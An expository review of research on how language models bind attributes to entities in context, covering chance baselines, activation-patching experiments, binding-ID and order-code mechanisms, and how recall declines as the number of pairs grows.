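# Why language models confuse which attribute belongs to which entity as the number of entities grows

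## The binding task and three explanations of why it fails

Binding means keeping track, within one context, of which attribute belongs to which entity. A model that reads "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam" and is then asked "What does Ann love?" has to answer "pie", even though "jam" is also a food that follows "loves" in the text. This is fairly easy with two people, but it gets harder as the list grows, as its entries become more alike, and as other text separates the list from the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, give everyday examples of where models need binding, such as the variables in a configuration file or the constraints that a user sets over several turns of a conversation.

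Binding requires knowing which attribute belongs to which entity, as well as which entities and attributes appear in the text. "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam" and "Ann loves jam, Joe loves pie" contain the same words, so a list of the names and foods in each would be identical and would not show who loves what. The number of possible assignments grows very fast. If each person loves a different food, two names and two foods allow two assignments, three of each allow six, and ten of each allow 3,628,800, of which only one is right. Psychologists have long studied a version of this problem in people, who must see a green square and a blue circle without mixing up the colours.

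### The task

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the task formally. The context is built by drawing n entities and n attributes from sets of possible ones, pairing them off, and writing one clause for each pair. The number n is the load. A query then names one of the entities, and the model succeeds if it gives the attribute paired with that entity a higher probability than any rival. Feng and Steinhardt query every entity in a context in turn, so a model cannot score well by always returning, say, the last attribute in the list.

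*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses a slightly more general form of the task. Items are bound together in entity groups, each a single clause, and a group may hold three items instead of two. The query may also run in either direction: in "What does Ann love?" the name is given and the food must be found, while in "Who loves pie?" the food is given and the name must be found. The two questions are about equally easy for a person, but they differ for a transformer because of the order of the words. Each item occurs only once in a context, since "Who loves pie?" would have two right answers if Joe loved pie as well.

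Ravulapalli and Chadha reduce the wording to lines that pair an entity with a one-word obligation, and they can insert filler text with nothing to bind between the list and the query. In all these versions, the facts stay the same and the model answers one question at a time. A good score therefore shows that a model can look up a fixed pairing, but not that it could revise the pairing after an event, an ability Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish from what they measure.

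### Two guessing baselines

A score on this task means little without a chance level to compare it with, and there are two. A model that uses nothing from the context can only guess from the whole pool of possible answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha put this chance level at 0.040, which corresponds to a pool of 25 obligations, and it doesn't change with the number of pairs in the context. A model that picks up which attributes are present, but not which entity each belongs to, can guess among those attributes. With n pairs it will be right 1/n of the time, which is 0.50 for two pairs, 0.33 for three and 0.10 for ten.

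The gap between the two baselines is widest when there are few pairs. With two pairs, a score of 0.50 is more than twelve times the pool baseline, yet a model could reach it without any binding by picking at random between the two attributes present. Suppose a model retrieves the answer in some fraction of cases and otherwise picks at random among the attributes present. A score of 0.60 then implies retrieval in 20% of cases when there are two pairs and in about 56% when there are ten.

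Papers use different baselines. Feng and Steinhardt compare only the attributes that occur in the context, so their chance level is 1/n. Ravulapalli and Chadha let the whole pool compete and compute their summary statistics against a fixed 0.040, so that the baseline doesn't change with load, the variable they study. That choice is reasonable, but some of the above-chance performance in their curves could come from a model that remembers which items appeared but not how they were paired.

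### How a transformer processes the list

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Experimenters usually choose names and attributes that are one token long, such as "Ann" and "pie", so that each occupies a single position in the sequence.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process using the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, one vector can hold several pieces of information at once. At the token "pie", it may carry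 both the word's identity and something about its clause. The model produces its answer at the last token of the text, where it converts the final state of the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Information moves from one token to another only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the token that is gathering information and a key vector at every token that it may read. It multiplies query and key together (a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way) to get a score for each token. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

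weight on token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all readable tokens

Finally, the head sums the tokens' contents in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the residual stream of the token that was gathering information. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls them a probability vector. A head therefore cannot attend more to one token without attending less to the rest.

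To answer "What does Ann love?", an attention head at the end of the question needs a query that matches the key at "pie" better than the key at "jam". Nothing in the word "pie" itself links it to Ann, so this can only happen if earlier layers have added that link to the residual stream at "pie". Feng and Steinhardt propose that they do this with a binding vector, a component that marks which pair a token belongs to.

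Token order limits where a model can store the link between an entity and its attribute. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so during training each token must not have access to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In "Ann loves pie", the state at "pie" can therefore include information about Ann, but the state at "Ann" cannot include anything about pie. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a thought experiment in which changing the attribute, but nothing before it, leaves the state at the entity token exactly the same. They caution that the entity token may still hold an address, such as "first person in the list", which a later token then shares. An experiment that fails to find "pie" in the state at "Ann" therefore doesn't prove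 that this state plays no part in the answer.

### Copying activations from one run to another

A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes anew for each text. The weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France because it holds in every text. They can't store which food Ann loves, because Ann may love pie in one text and jam in the next, and the same weights have to produce the right answer for both. The information that distinguishes the two texts must therefore be in the activations. Feng and Steinhardt give an example that needs both kinds of information. From "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", the model has to recover Bob's country from the context and Bangkok from what it learned in training. For binding, the weights supply the procedure that makes and reads the marks.

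No set of recall scores, however complete, can show where that procedure breaks. Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate this with a two-stage sketch in which a model keeps the queried value with probability s, retrieves it with probability a if it has kept it, and otherwise guesses, with probability b of being right. Recall is then b + (1 − b) × s × a. With b at their chance level of 0.04, a model that loses half the values and retrieves all the others scores 0.52, and so does a model that keeps every value and retrieves half of them.

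To learn more, researchers change the activations themselves. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an interchange intervention as running a model on a base input while fixing some internal variables at the values they would have had on a different, source input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this technique, also called activation patching, with two short prompts. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation, such as the output of one layer, with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap layer by layer shows where the model holds that information.

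For binding, the source is another list. Feng and Steinhardt copy the activations at a single entity or attribute token, across all layers, and hold the activations at the other context tokens at their old values so that the change cannot spread through them. If the base list begins "Ann loves pie" and also says that Joe loves jam, and the source list begins "Tim loves ale", one can copy the state at "ale" over the state at "pie" and ask what Ann and Joe love. If the answer for Ann did not change, the state at "pie" would not matter to the outcome. If her answer became "ale" while Joe's stayed "jam", that state would hold Ann's attribute and nothing that the model needs for Joe's. These swaps bear on how a model stores a pairing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead swap activations at the last token of the question, where the model assembles whatever it uses to find the answer, so their swaps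 bear on how it retrieves a pairing.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a swap can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Exchanging the Louvre and the Colosseum will not uncover the part of the model that registers the language of the sentence, since both prompts are in English. Results from lists of two pairs also do not automatically carry over to longer lists or other kinds of prompt.

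### Three explanations of the errors

The first explanation is crosstalk, in which the vectors of different pairs overlap, so reading one also picks up others. Suppose the model marks each pair with a unit vector and finds the answer by taking the dot product of the queried pair's mark with every mark in the list. The right pair scores 1 and a pair with a perpendicular mark scores 0, but a pair whose mark is 26 degrees from the right one scores 0.9, so a little noise can put it ahead. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if the model uses few dimensions for its marks, more pairs must mean more overlap. If crosstalk is the cause, a wrong answer should be the attribute of the pair whose mark most resembles the right one, wherever that pair is in the list.

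In the position confusion explanation, the model instead finds the answer by the pair's place in the list. For example, Ann is in the fourth clause, so the model looks for the food in the fourth clause. Errors arise because the signal for "fourth" is too imprecise to identify a single clause. Wrong answers should then come mostly from the third and fifth clauses, and less often from clauses farther away.

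Attention dilution can cause errors even if the model does not confuse one pair with another. Attention weights must sum to one, so each additional token takes a share, and the right token may end up with too little. If the right token has a score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0, the right one receives 94% of the weight among ten tokens, 60% among a hundred, and 13% among a thousand. Vaswani and colleagues described a similar effect in 2017 as "reduced effective resolution" from averaging over positions, and proposed multiple heads to counteract it. A model could also compensate by scoring the right token higher. In this example, an increase of about 2.3 makes up for a tenfold longer text. If the model does not compensate, errors should increase with the length of the text even when the number of pairs stays the same, and no particular wrong pair should be favoured. If the model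 receives very little information from the list, it might even answer with a food that the text never mentioned.

These accounts can all be true of one model, and crosstalk and position confusion can be hard to tell apart. If neighbouring pairs have the most similar marks, both will make the model confuse neighbours. Separating them requires measuring the marks themselves or moving a mark without moving the clause. Dilution is easier to isolate in principle, because filler lengthens the text without adding pairs. Adding pairs without lengthening the text is harder. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that in their own design each additional pair also adds tokens and changes the distance to the question, so a falling score on longer lists could reflect the number of pairs, the length or both. A clean test would vary the number of pairs while keeping the total number of tokens and the position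 of the queried entity fixed.

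## How recall falls as pairs are added

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall while varying the number of lines in their lists of entities and obligations. Each query was an unfinished sentence, "The task for X is:", where X was an entity chosen at random from the list. The model was right if it gave the correct obligation the highest score of the 25 possible ones. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), a companion paper on the same task, describes the words in more detail. The researchers drew the obligations from 25 action words and the entities from 47 nouns, and kept only words that a given model reads as a single token. They made new pairs for every trial, so a model gains nothing from what it learned in training about which obligation suits which noun.

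Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall in 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters on lists of up to 64 pairs, using six random seeds at each length, and released the full curves. They also tested a wider set of 30 open models from ten families, with up to 12 billion parameters, but for these their data contain only the list length at which recall had fallen more than halfway to chance. They did not train any of these models further.

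The paper is a preprint under review, and both authors work at a company, Efficient Computation Inc. The task is also artificial, because every line has the same form and every answer is one word, whereas real documents state facts in many different ways.

### Normalised recall, K50 and the threshold k*

Some models make mistakes even with a single pair in the list, when there is nothing to confuse it with. To separate this weakness from the effect of load, Ravulapalli and Chadha rescale each model's recall so that 1 stands for its own score on one pair and 0 stands for chance:

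normalised recall at n = (recall at n − 0.04) / (recall at one pair − 0.04)

A model that scores 0.94 on one pair and 0.49 on ten pairs has a normalised recall of 0.5 at ten pairs. In the full curves, 11 of the 12 models scored between 0.918 and 0.99 on one pair, so the rescaling changes little for them. The exception, Pythia-160M, scored 0.589.

K50 is the load at which a smooth curve fitted to normalised recall falls to one half. The wider sweep uses a cruder measure, k*, the smallest load tested at which recall was below the midpoint between the one-pair score and chance.

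Neither number means much for a model that can't recall even one pair. Pythia-70M scored 0.070 on a single pair, against a chance level of 0.040. Its midpoint, halfway between the two, was 0.055, so a few lucky guesses could move its threshold. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded it. Across the remaining 29 models, k* runs from 3 to 24, an eightfold range that would have been twelvefold with Pythia-70M included.

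A low k* is also weak evidence of binding. A model that picks at random from the n obligations in the list would score 1/n, giving it a K50 of about 1.9 and a k* of 2. A model needs to do only slightly better to reach a k* of 3, the lowest value among the 29.

The sweep could not measure a k* above 24, and three models reached that limit. Their values are censored, meaning that the true k* is known only to be at least 24. Treating 24 as the exact figure would understate these models and make them look equal when they may differ widely. OPT-1.3B was also censored in an early round of the full-curve measurements, which stopped at 24 pairs. When Ravulapalli and Chadha extended the lists to 64 pairs, its K50 came out at 38.1. OLMo-2-1B's recall was still above one half at 64 pairs, so they left it out of the analyses that need an exact K50.

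The two sets of results don't always agree. The sweep gives OPT-1.3B a k* of 10, which differs from its K50 by a factor of nearly four, although both are meant to mark the same midpoint. It also gives the three GPT-2 models a k* of 3, while in the full-curve measurements the same family did too poorly on one pair to be included. Ravulapalli and Chadha attribute the GPT-2 disagreement to a difference between the two measurements. The OPT-1.3B gap suggests that K50 and k* are more useful for comparing models within one set of results than as fixed properties of a model.

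### How gradual the decline is

A threshold can make a smooth decline look sudden. Suppose a researcher tests a model with only 8 and 12 pairs, and its normalised recall is 0.56 at 8 and 0.45 at 12. Recall has fallen by only 0.11, but the model's k* is 12, which could make it seem able to hold 8 pairs but not 12. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not rule out this artefact in the wider sweep, which kept only the thresholds, so they do not treat k* as evidence of a sharp limit.

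To describe the full curves, they fitted a logistic function:

r(n) = 1 / (1 + (n / K50)^slope)

Here r(n) is normalised recall at n pairs. When n equals K50, n / K50 is 1, so r is one half whatever the slope. The slope sets how quickly recall falls around that point. Across 11 models, the fitted slopes ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8. The table gives normalised recall for three imaginary models, each with a K50 of 10.

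| Pairs in the list | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 69% | 83% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 41% | 33% | 22% |
| 40 | 33% | 20% | 8% |

Fitted recall falls gradually even at the steepest slope. Doubling the list from 10 pairs to 20 lowers recall by 28 percentage points at slope 1.8, 17 at slope 1 and 9 at slope 0.5. But a logistic function with a finite slope is always smooth, so a good fit does not prove that actual recall changes smoothly.

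K50 is a poor guide to how many pairs a model can handle reliably, since about half of its performance above chance has gone by then. Solving the formula for the load at which 90% of normalised recall remains gives

n = K50 × (1/9)^(1/slope)

With a K50 of 10, the fitted curve falls to 90% normalised recall at 1.1 pairs if the slope is 1, and at about 3 pairs if it is 1.8. At a slope of 0.5 it does so at 0.12 pairs, which is impossible because normalised recall at one pair is 100% by definition. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the fitted function does not have to pass through that point, and the first row of the table shows the mismatch. The formula is therefore least reliable for very short lists, where the measured scores are a better guide.

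Differences in slope can also reverse the ranking of two models by recall as lists get longer. According to the formula, a model with a K50 of 20 and a slope of 0.8 has better recall on lists of ten pairs than a model with a K50 of 10 and a slope of 1.8, but worse recall on lists of five or fewer. Ravulapalli and Chadha derive this reversal from the formula and do not claim to have seen it in their models. Their data make it plausible, though, because the models with higher K50 tended to have shallower slopes (the correlation between log K50 and log slope was −0.84).

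Someone choosing a model for a real task needs a certain share of right answers. If a model scores 0.92 on one pair and the task requires 0.90, its normalised recall can fall by only about 2% as pairs are added. A task may also need several pairs at once. If a model recalls each of eight pairs 95% of the time, its chance of getting all eight right is 66% if its errors are independent, but could be anywhere between 60% and 95% depending on how often its errors occur together.

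### Separating the number of pairs from the length of the text

Each line in Ravulapalli and Chadha's lists has about four tokens, so going from 8 pairs to 64 lengthens the list from roughly 32 tokens to 256. Their curves therefore do not separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of list length. Lists of more than 25 pairs must also repeat some of the 25 obligations, so a model that reads the wrong line will occasionally give the right answer.

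Studies of people have the same difficulty. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), human readers answered questions about stories at four levels of complexity. On one of the two tasks, their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the most complex, but the more complex stories were also longer. The paper concludes that the number of entities and relations limits readers more than how recently they read the relevant fact.

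*Screening Is Enough* (2026) isolates the effect of text length by varying the length while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Its test, ABCDigits, always pairs the same 26 capital letters with integers, so a falling score cannot come from a growing number of keys. The test can't show what happens when the number of pairs changes.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) instead held the length of the text fixed in one experiment. Its texts are streams of updates to as many as 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "tools". Each key receives many values in turn, and the model must report the last value of each key it is asked about. The fixed-length experiment always included all 46 keys and varied only how many the model had to report. Another experiment increased the number of keys in the stream, which made the text longer. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of keys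 in both, and the two sets of curves were nearly identical. With the length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick reported almost every value correctly when it had to track two keys and fewer than 5% when it had to track 46.

This is good evidence that length alone does not cause the decline, but weaker evidence that the number of pairs in the text does. The text in the fixed-length experiment always contained 46 keys, and Llama 4 Maverick did very well when only two of them mattered. Wang and Sun named the relevant keys before the stream as well as after it, so a model could ignore the rest from the start. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, the question comes only after the list and could be about any pair. Wang and Sun's models also had to write more answers as the number of tracked keys rose, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha's always answered one question.

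Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, varied the number of pairs and the length of the text separately. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a list of rules that each replace one word with another, followed by a text of unrelated words to rewrite. Each rule acts as a pair, and a program can check every replacement. The tests covered 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, totaling 642,430 replacements. With this many combinations, he could estimate how much a longer rule list reduced accuracy while holding the text length and the rule's position constant.

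He reports that drop in logits, where the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the logit by 0.43, with a margin of error of 0.10. That would take a model from 95% correct to about 92.5%, or from 50% to about 39%. The logistic formula above also implies a constant drop per doubling, equal to 0.69 times the slope, so Kutomanov's figure corresponds to a slope of about 0.6, near the shallow end of the range that Ravulapalli and Chadha found. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and models differ and Kutomanov used raw rather than normalised accuracy. His figure also leaves out a further drop in long lists, which comes from their late entries. The model applied the 65th to 128th rules less well than the first, by about one logit.

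Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini can hold 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if every word in the text needs replacing. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly in a text built from only eight different words. It made nearly all of them correctly in a longer text with 64 different words, where it had to use the rules far less often. These estimates come from one researcher and one model, and they may change. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), which uses the same kind of task, allows the spread in difficulty between requests to vary with load and revises the capacity estimates as a result.

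Other tests measure load in ways largely unrelated to the number of pairs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects go into and out of boxes, and measures load as the number of operations on the queried box. Operations on other boxes lengthen the text but do not add to the load. A decline in accuracy as the load rises shows how well a model handles repeated changes to one entity, which a fixed list of pairs does not test.

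### Sudden collapses in other tasks

Recall can also fall abruptly. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of mixing them at random, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some point and then suddenly dropped to almost zero. That point differed between models and came later for larger models of the same family. The drop was in accuracy itself, so it was not an artefact of applying a threshold. Even with the updates mixed, a few models, including Grok 3 mini, stayed fairly accurate at first and then dropped sharply as the number of keys grew.

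Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes a similar split in IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that asks models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 declined linearly, and GPT-4o lost accuracy fastest at the start. IFScale does not test binding, because the required words are not paired with anything, but it shows that the shape of a load curve can vary between models on the same task. In Kutomanov's own data, GPT-4o mini lost the line structure of its answer in all nine requests with 256 rules, so he left those requests out of the curve.

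Ravulapalli and Chadha found that recall declined gradually in small models on one kind of list, and this pattern may not carry over to larger models or other arrangements of the text. The evidence that recall falls at all is much stronger. Wang and Sun saw it fall in every model they tested, including large commercial ones, and suggest that this is an inherent property of transformers. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that performance on memory tasks worsened as load increased across a varied set of pretrained models. But they trained a two-layer transformer to solve the same tasks perfectly. So the transformer's design does not impose the limit, at least for those tasks, and the more likely cause is how pretrained models store and retrieve the items.

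## How a model marks which attribute goes with which entity

Feng and Steinhardt's binding ID mechanism was the first detailed account of how a model links "pie" to "Ann". Later work has kept its outline but changed several parts, including what the mark records and how many marks a pair can need.

In "Ann loves pie, Joe loves jam", the proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, which does not depend on the words in the pair. Ann's pair gets label 0 and Joe's gets label 1.
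2. The activations at "Ann" hold the name together with label 0.
3. The activations at "pie" hold the food together with label 0.
4. When the question names Ann, the model returns the attribute whose label matches hers.

On this account, the state at "pie" contains the label it shares with Ann, but no information about Ann herself. Nothing but the label at these tokens should affect the answer. The account therefore predicts that replacing the state at one token will change that item without changing the rest of the pairing, and that moving a token elsewhere in the text will make no difference, because the label moves with it.

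Feng and Steinhardt tested both with their sentences about people who live in capital cities, using contexts of two pairs and LLaMA-30b, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model. When they copied in the state of a country from another context, the model gave the new country's capital for the first person and still answered correctly for the second. If the state at a country also recorded its original owner, the copy would have brought the wrong person's name with it, and the model should have failed to answer. Copying the state of a name worked too, although they also had to copy the token after the name because it carries binding information as well.

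Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. In a multiple-choice task, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13b had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Two contexts listed the words in the same order but with the letters swapped. Copying the activations at the end of each word from one context to the other swapped the letters almost completely. If the model had used binding IDs, this would have changed nothing, because the words and their binding IDs were the same in both contexts. The activations at each word must have contained the letter itself, which they call direct binding.

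### Moving a token after the model has marked it

The second prediction is harder to test because rearranging the words would also change the labels. Feng and Steinhardt avoided this problem with rotary position embeddings, which LLaMA and many other models use to encode token positions. In every layer, these models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than adding the position to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change the angle so that the model processes an already computed state as if it were at a different position, without changing the state itself.

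Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places, then did the same with the two countries. Moving the names barely changed the results, whereas a model that paired items by their position in the text would have swapped its answers. Moving the countries shifted the results a little, because a country that appeared later became more likely as an answer whichever person the question named. They attribute this shift to a known tendency of rotary embeddings to reduce attention to distant tokens.

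To remove that bias, they subtract each attribute's median log probability before picking the highest-scoring one. The correction doesn't use the right pairing, so it cannot create binding where there is none. But the accuracies they report measure how much information about the pairing the activations contain, and the uncorrected model might answer less accurately.

### Changing the pairing by addition

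Feng and Steinhardt next proposed that the model attaches a label by simple addition. If a is an attribute and k is the number of its pair, the state at the attribute's token is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) stands for the word and b(k) is the binding vector. Entities follow the same formula with their own f and b. The binding vector never appears alone, but differences between binding vectors are easy to estimate. The researchers averaged the states of second attributes over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first attributes. The word parts roughly cancel, which leaves b(1) − b(0).

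Adding this difference at "pie" and subtracting it at "jam" should give each food the other pair's mark without changing either word. The model should then answer "jam" for Ann. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b still gave the original answer in 100 sampled two-pair contexts. The random vectors had the same length as the estimated differences.

| Marks changed | Estimated difference, first person | Estimated difference, second person | Random vector, first person | Random vector, second person |
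|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A score near zero means the model gave the other person's attribute almost every time. If the edit had only damaged the marks, the model would have guessed between the two attributes and scored about 0.50. Changing the marks on both the entities and the attributes restored the original answers, because each entity again shared a mark with its own attribute.

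The edited pairing also holds when the model has to reason further. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to work out a person's city from the country and then find which colour the resident of that city liked. It scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people without edits, between 0.24 and 0.28 after a change to one side of the pairing, and 0.71 and 0.77 after a change to both. The low scores are roughly what a complete reversal would give (about 0.27 and 0.21), given the mistakes the model makes without edits.

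Binding vectors also carry over from one kind of text to another. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors in three-pair contexts about capitals with vectors estimated from other contexts. Accuracy was 0.88 with vectors from the same task, 0.87 with vectors from sentences that list all the names before all the countries, 0.80 with vectors from sentences about fruit, and 0.71 with vectors from sentences about coloured shapes. Vectors from short biographies gave only 0.47, compared with 0.31 for random vectors and 0.33 for guessing. Each attribute in the biographies runs for about a sentence, so a method that edits one token probably misses much of it.

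Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller networks from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs and a query. Exchanging the marks flipped the answer every time, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The flip rate fell to 44% when each token had kept a single role, entity or attribute, throughout training. The results support the original idea, but two pairs are too few to test how well it holds as the number of pairs grows.

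### Nearby binding vectors are hard to tell apart

The abstract labels 0, 1 and 2 are equally distinct, but the vectors that represent them can be close together or far apart. To test whether this distance matters in the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt took the differences b(1) − b(0) and b(2) − b(0) from three-pair contexts and used them as the axes of a plane. In a two-pair context, they first gave both pairs the same mark, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then moved the first pair's mark to a fixed point in the plane and tried the second pair's mark at many points on a grid.

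Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two points were close and recovered when they were far enough apart, even at points well outside the triangle formed by the model's own three marks. The model can therefore use almost any point in this plane as a label, rather than only a fixed set, provided that no other pair is too near.

This matters more for capacity than the swap results do, because a limited region holds only so many points that are far enough apart for a noisy readout to distinguish. But the experiment examined one plane and two pairs at a time, so it does not show how many points fit or where a model would put the marks for a longer list.

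Feng and Steinhardt suspected that attention heads do the comparing, since attention scores could measure distance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for binding information in the query and key vectors and recovers a subspace that encodes the order of the entity groups. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's guess and suggests that the marks record the groups' order.

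### The marks encode order in the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, examined lists of seven pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". For 1,000 lists, they collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the question, "Box Z contains the". They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 8, the boxes were arranged along one direction by their order in the list, whatever their letters. They saw a similar pattern in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

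To check that the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the state of the first box along it in equal steps. One list held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. Without the edit, the model answered coffee, and the six steps produced stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The answer moved down the list but repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next. This agrees with the continuous space that Feng and Steinhardt found. Averaged over many lists, each attribute's score peaked at roughly the step that matched its place.

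The direction encodes order even when there is nothing to bind. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists to mention each object and box together without relating them, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The positions of objects and boxes along the direction still matched strongly, only slightly less than before. The model therefore stores something closer to "second item mentioned" than to "belongs to Box F" here. When each box has one object, a shared number is enough for the model to recover the pairing.

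The study used artificial texts, and every question gave the box and asked for the object. It examined only the question, so it does not explain how the model writes order into the list or which attention heads use it. On the first point, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies commonly found that order information forms at the entity tokens in intermediate layers, and that the model then transfers it to the last token to retrieve the answer.

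### Order in the list and position in the text

These results are consistent with the earlier test, in which names could exchange positions without affecting the answers. A token's position in the text, such as fourteenth, is different from its pair's place in the list, such as second. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent text position of states that the model had already computed. Those states already contained the pair's place in the list, so changing their text position did not change it.

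Their experiments could not have shown that the marks encode order, because each binding vector was an average over all the first pairs or all the second pairs. Any consistent difference between the first and second pairs would have worked equally well.

In 2024, Dai and colleagues separated a pair's position in the text from its place in the list by adding words with nothing to bind. An opening such as "I will find out that" moves every pair further along in the text without changing their order. The value along the order direction followed the pair's place in the list and had almost no correlation with the length of the opening. They also put a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. One step along the direction still produced the second pair's object, whereas it should have landed on an interjection if a step meant moving a few tokens forward.

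A model could count names, sentences or facts, and these counts usually match. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separated them with sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, Zhou compared the state at the last token of the question with the average state for questions about each place in the list. The state for Carol was closer to the average for the second fact than for the third in 96% to 99% of cases.

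Zhou also averaged the change in this state between a question about one fact and a question about another, then added the resulting vector to questions about new lists with other names and foods. In lists of four facts, this moved the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, while random directions did so in at most 0.01%. When extra text made order and token distance point to different facts, the vector followed order, by a margin of 72 percentage points in Qwen and less in the other two. The evidence for a shared order code is therefore strong in Qwen and weaker in Llama, where the average vector usually failed to redirect the answer. Models can also find an answer by the name in the question or by a direct pointer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they do so more in long lists.

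### Marks for several relations at once

A single number per pair is enough when each person loves one food, but not when a text gives the country where a table was made, the country that designed it and the country that banned it. All three attributes belong to the same entity, so a mark for the entity alone would not distinguish them.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with three entities and four relations, or twelve attributes in all. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the facts as short stories, 1,000 in each of five subject areas, and numbered the entities and the relations in order of introduction. For every attribute, they recorded the state in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the directions most closely related to a set of labels,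 they recovered both the entity number and the relation number from a handful of dimensions. When plotted on the first two dimensions, the attributes formed a grid with entities along one direction and relations along the other. The researchers call each entity-relation combination a cell.

They then moved an attribute's state to points all over this plane and asked for that attribute each time. Its score was highest inside its own cell and declined smoothly outside it. Disturbing the states within the plane reduced accuracy sharply, while an equivalent disturbance in random directions had little or no effect. When they shifted the relation number in the question by one, the score of the original answer fell and that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell rose.

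All these questions took the form of an analogy, "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The researchers chose this form because a direct question would let the model match a phrase in the story and copy what follows. The grid is therefore good evidence about what a model can use without this shortcut, but weaker evidence about ordinary questions, where the shortcut is usually available.

The relation number partly reflects meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of stating someone's job, produced similar states. The grid's location also changed with the subject area, and directions learned from stories about cities often predicted the numbers poorly in stories about something else. A shift in activation space corrected much of this, but Dai and colleagues computed the shift separately for each cell, which by itself produces some of the agreement. Feng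 and Steinhardt's transfers between tasks avoided this problem because subtracting one pair's mark from another's cancels any constant offset.

The same directions predicted numbers with uneven gaps, such as 1, 5, 30 and 100, almost as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers conclude that the model stores rank and not an exact count. That is plausible, but the test alone does not establish it, because a linear fit can recover any consistent numbering of four groups of points spread over three or more dimensions, even one that ignores order. The plots are more convincing because the groups line up in sequence. The grid also held up across 13 arrangements in which entities had different sets of relations, and when later mentions came in a different order. However, the stories are synthetic, with no more than twelve facts each, and the study does not identify the attention heads that read the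 grid or compare it with other ways of finding the answer.

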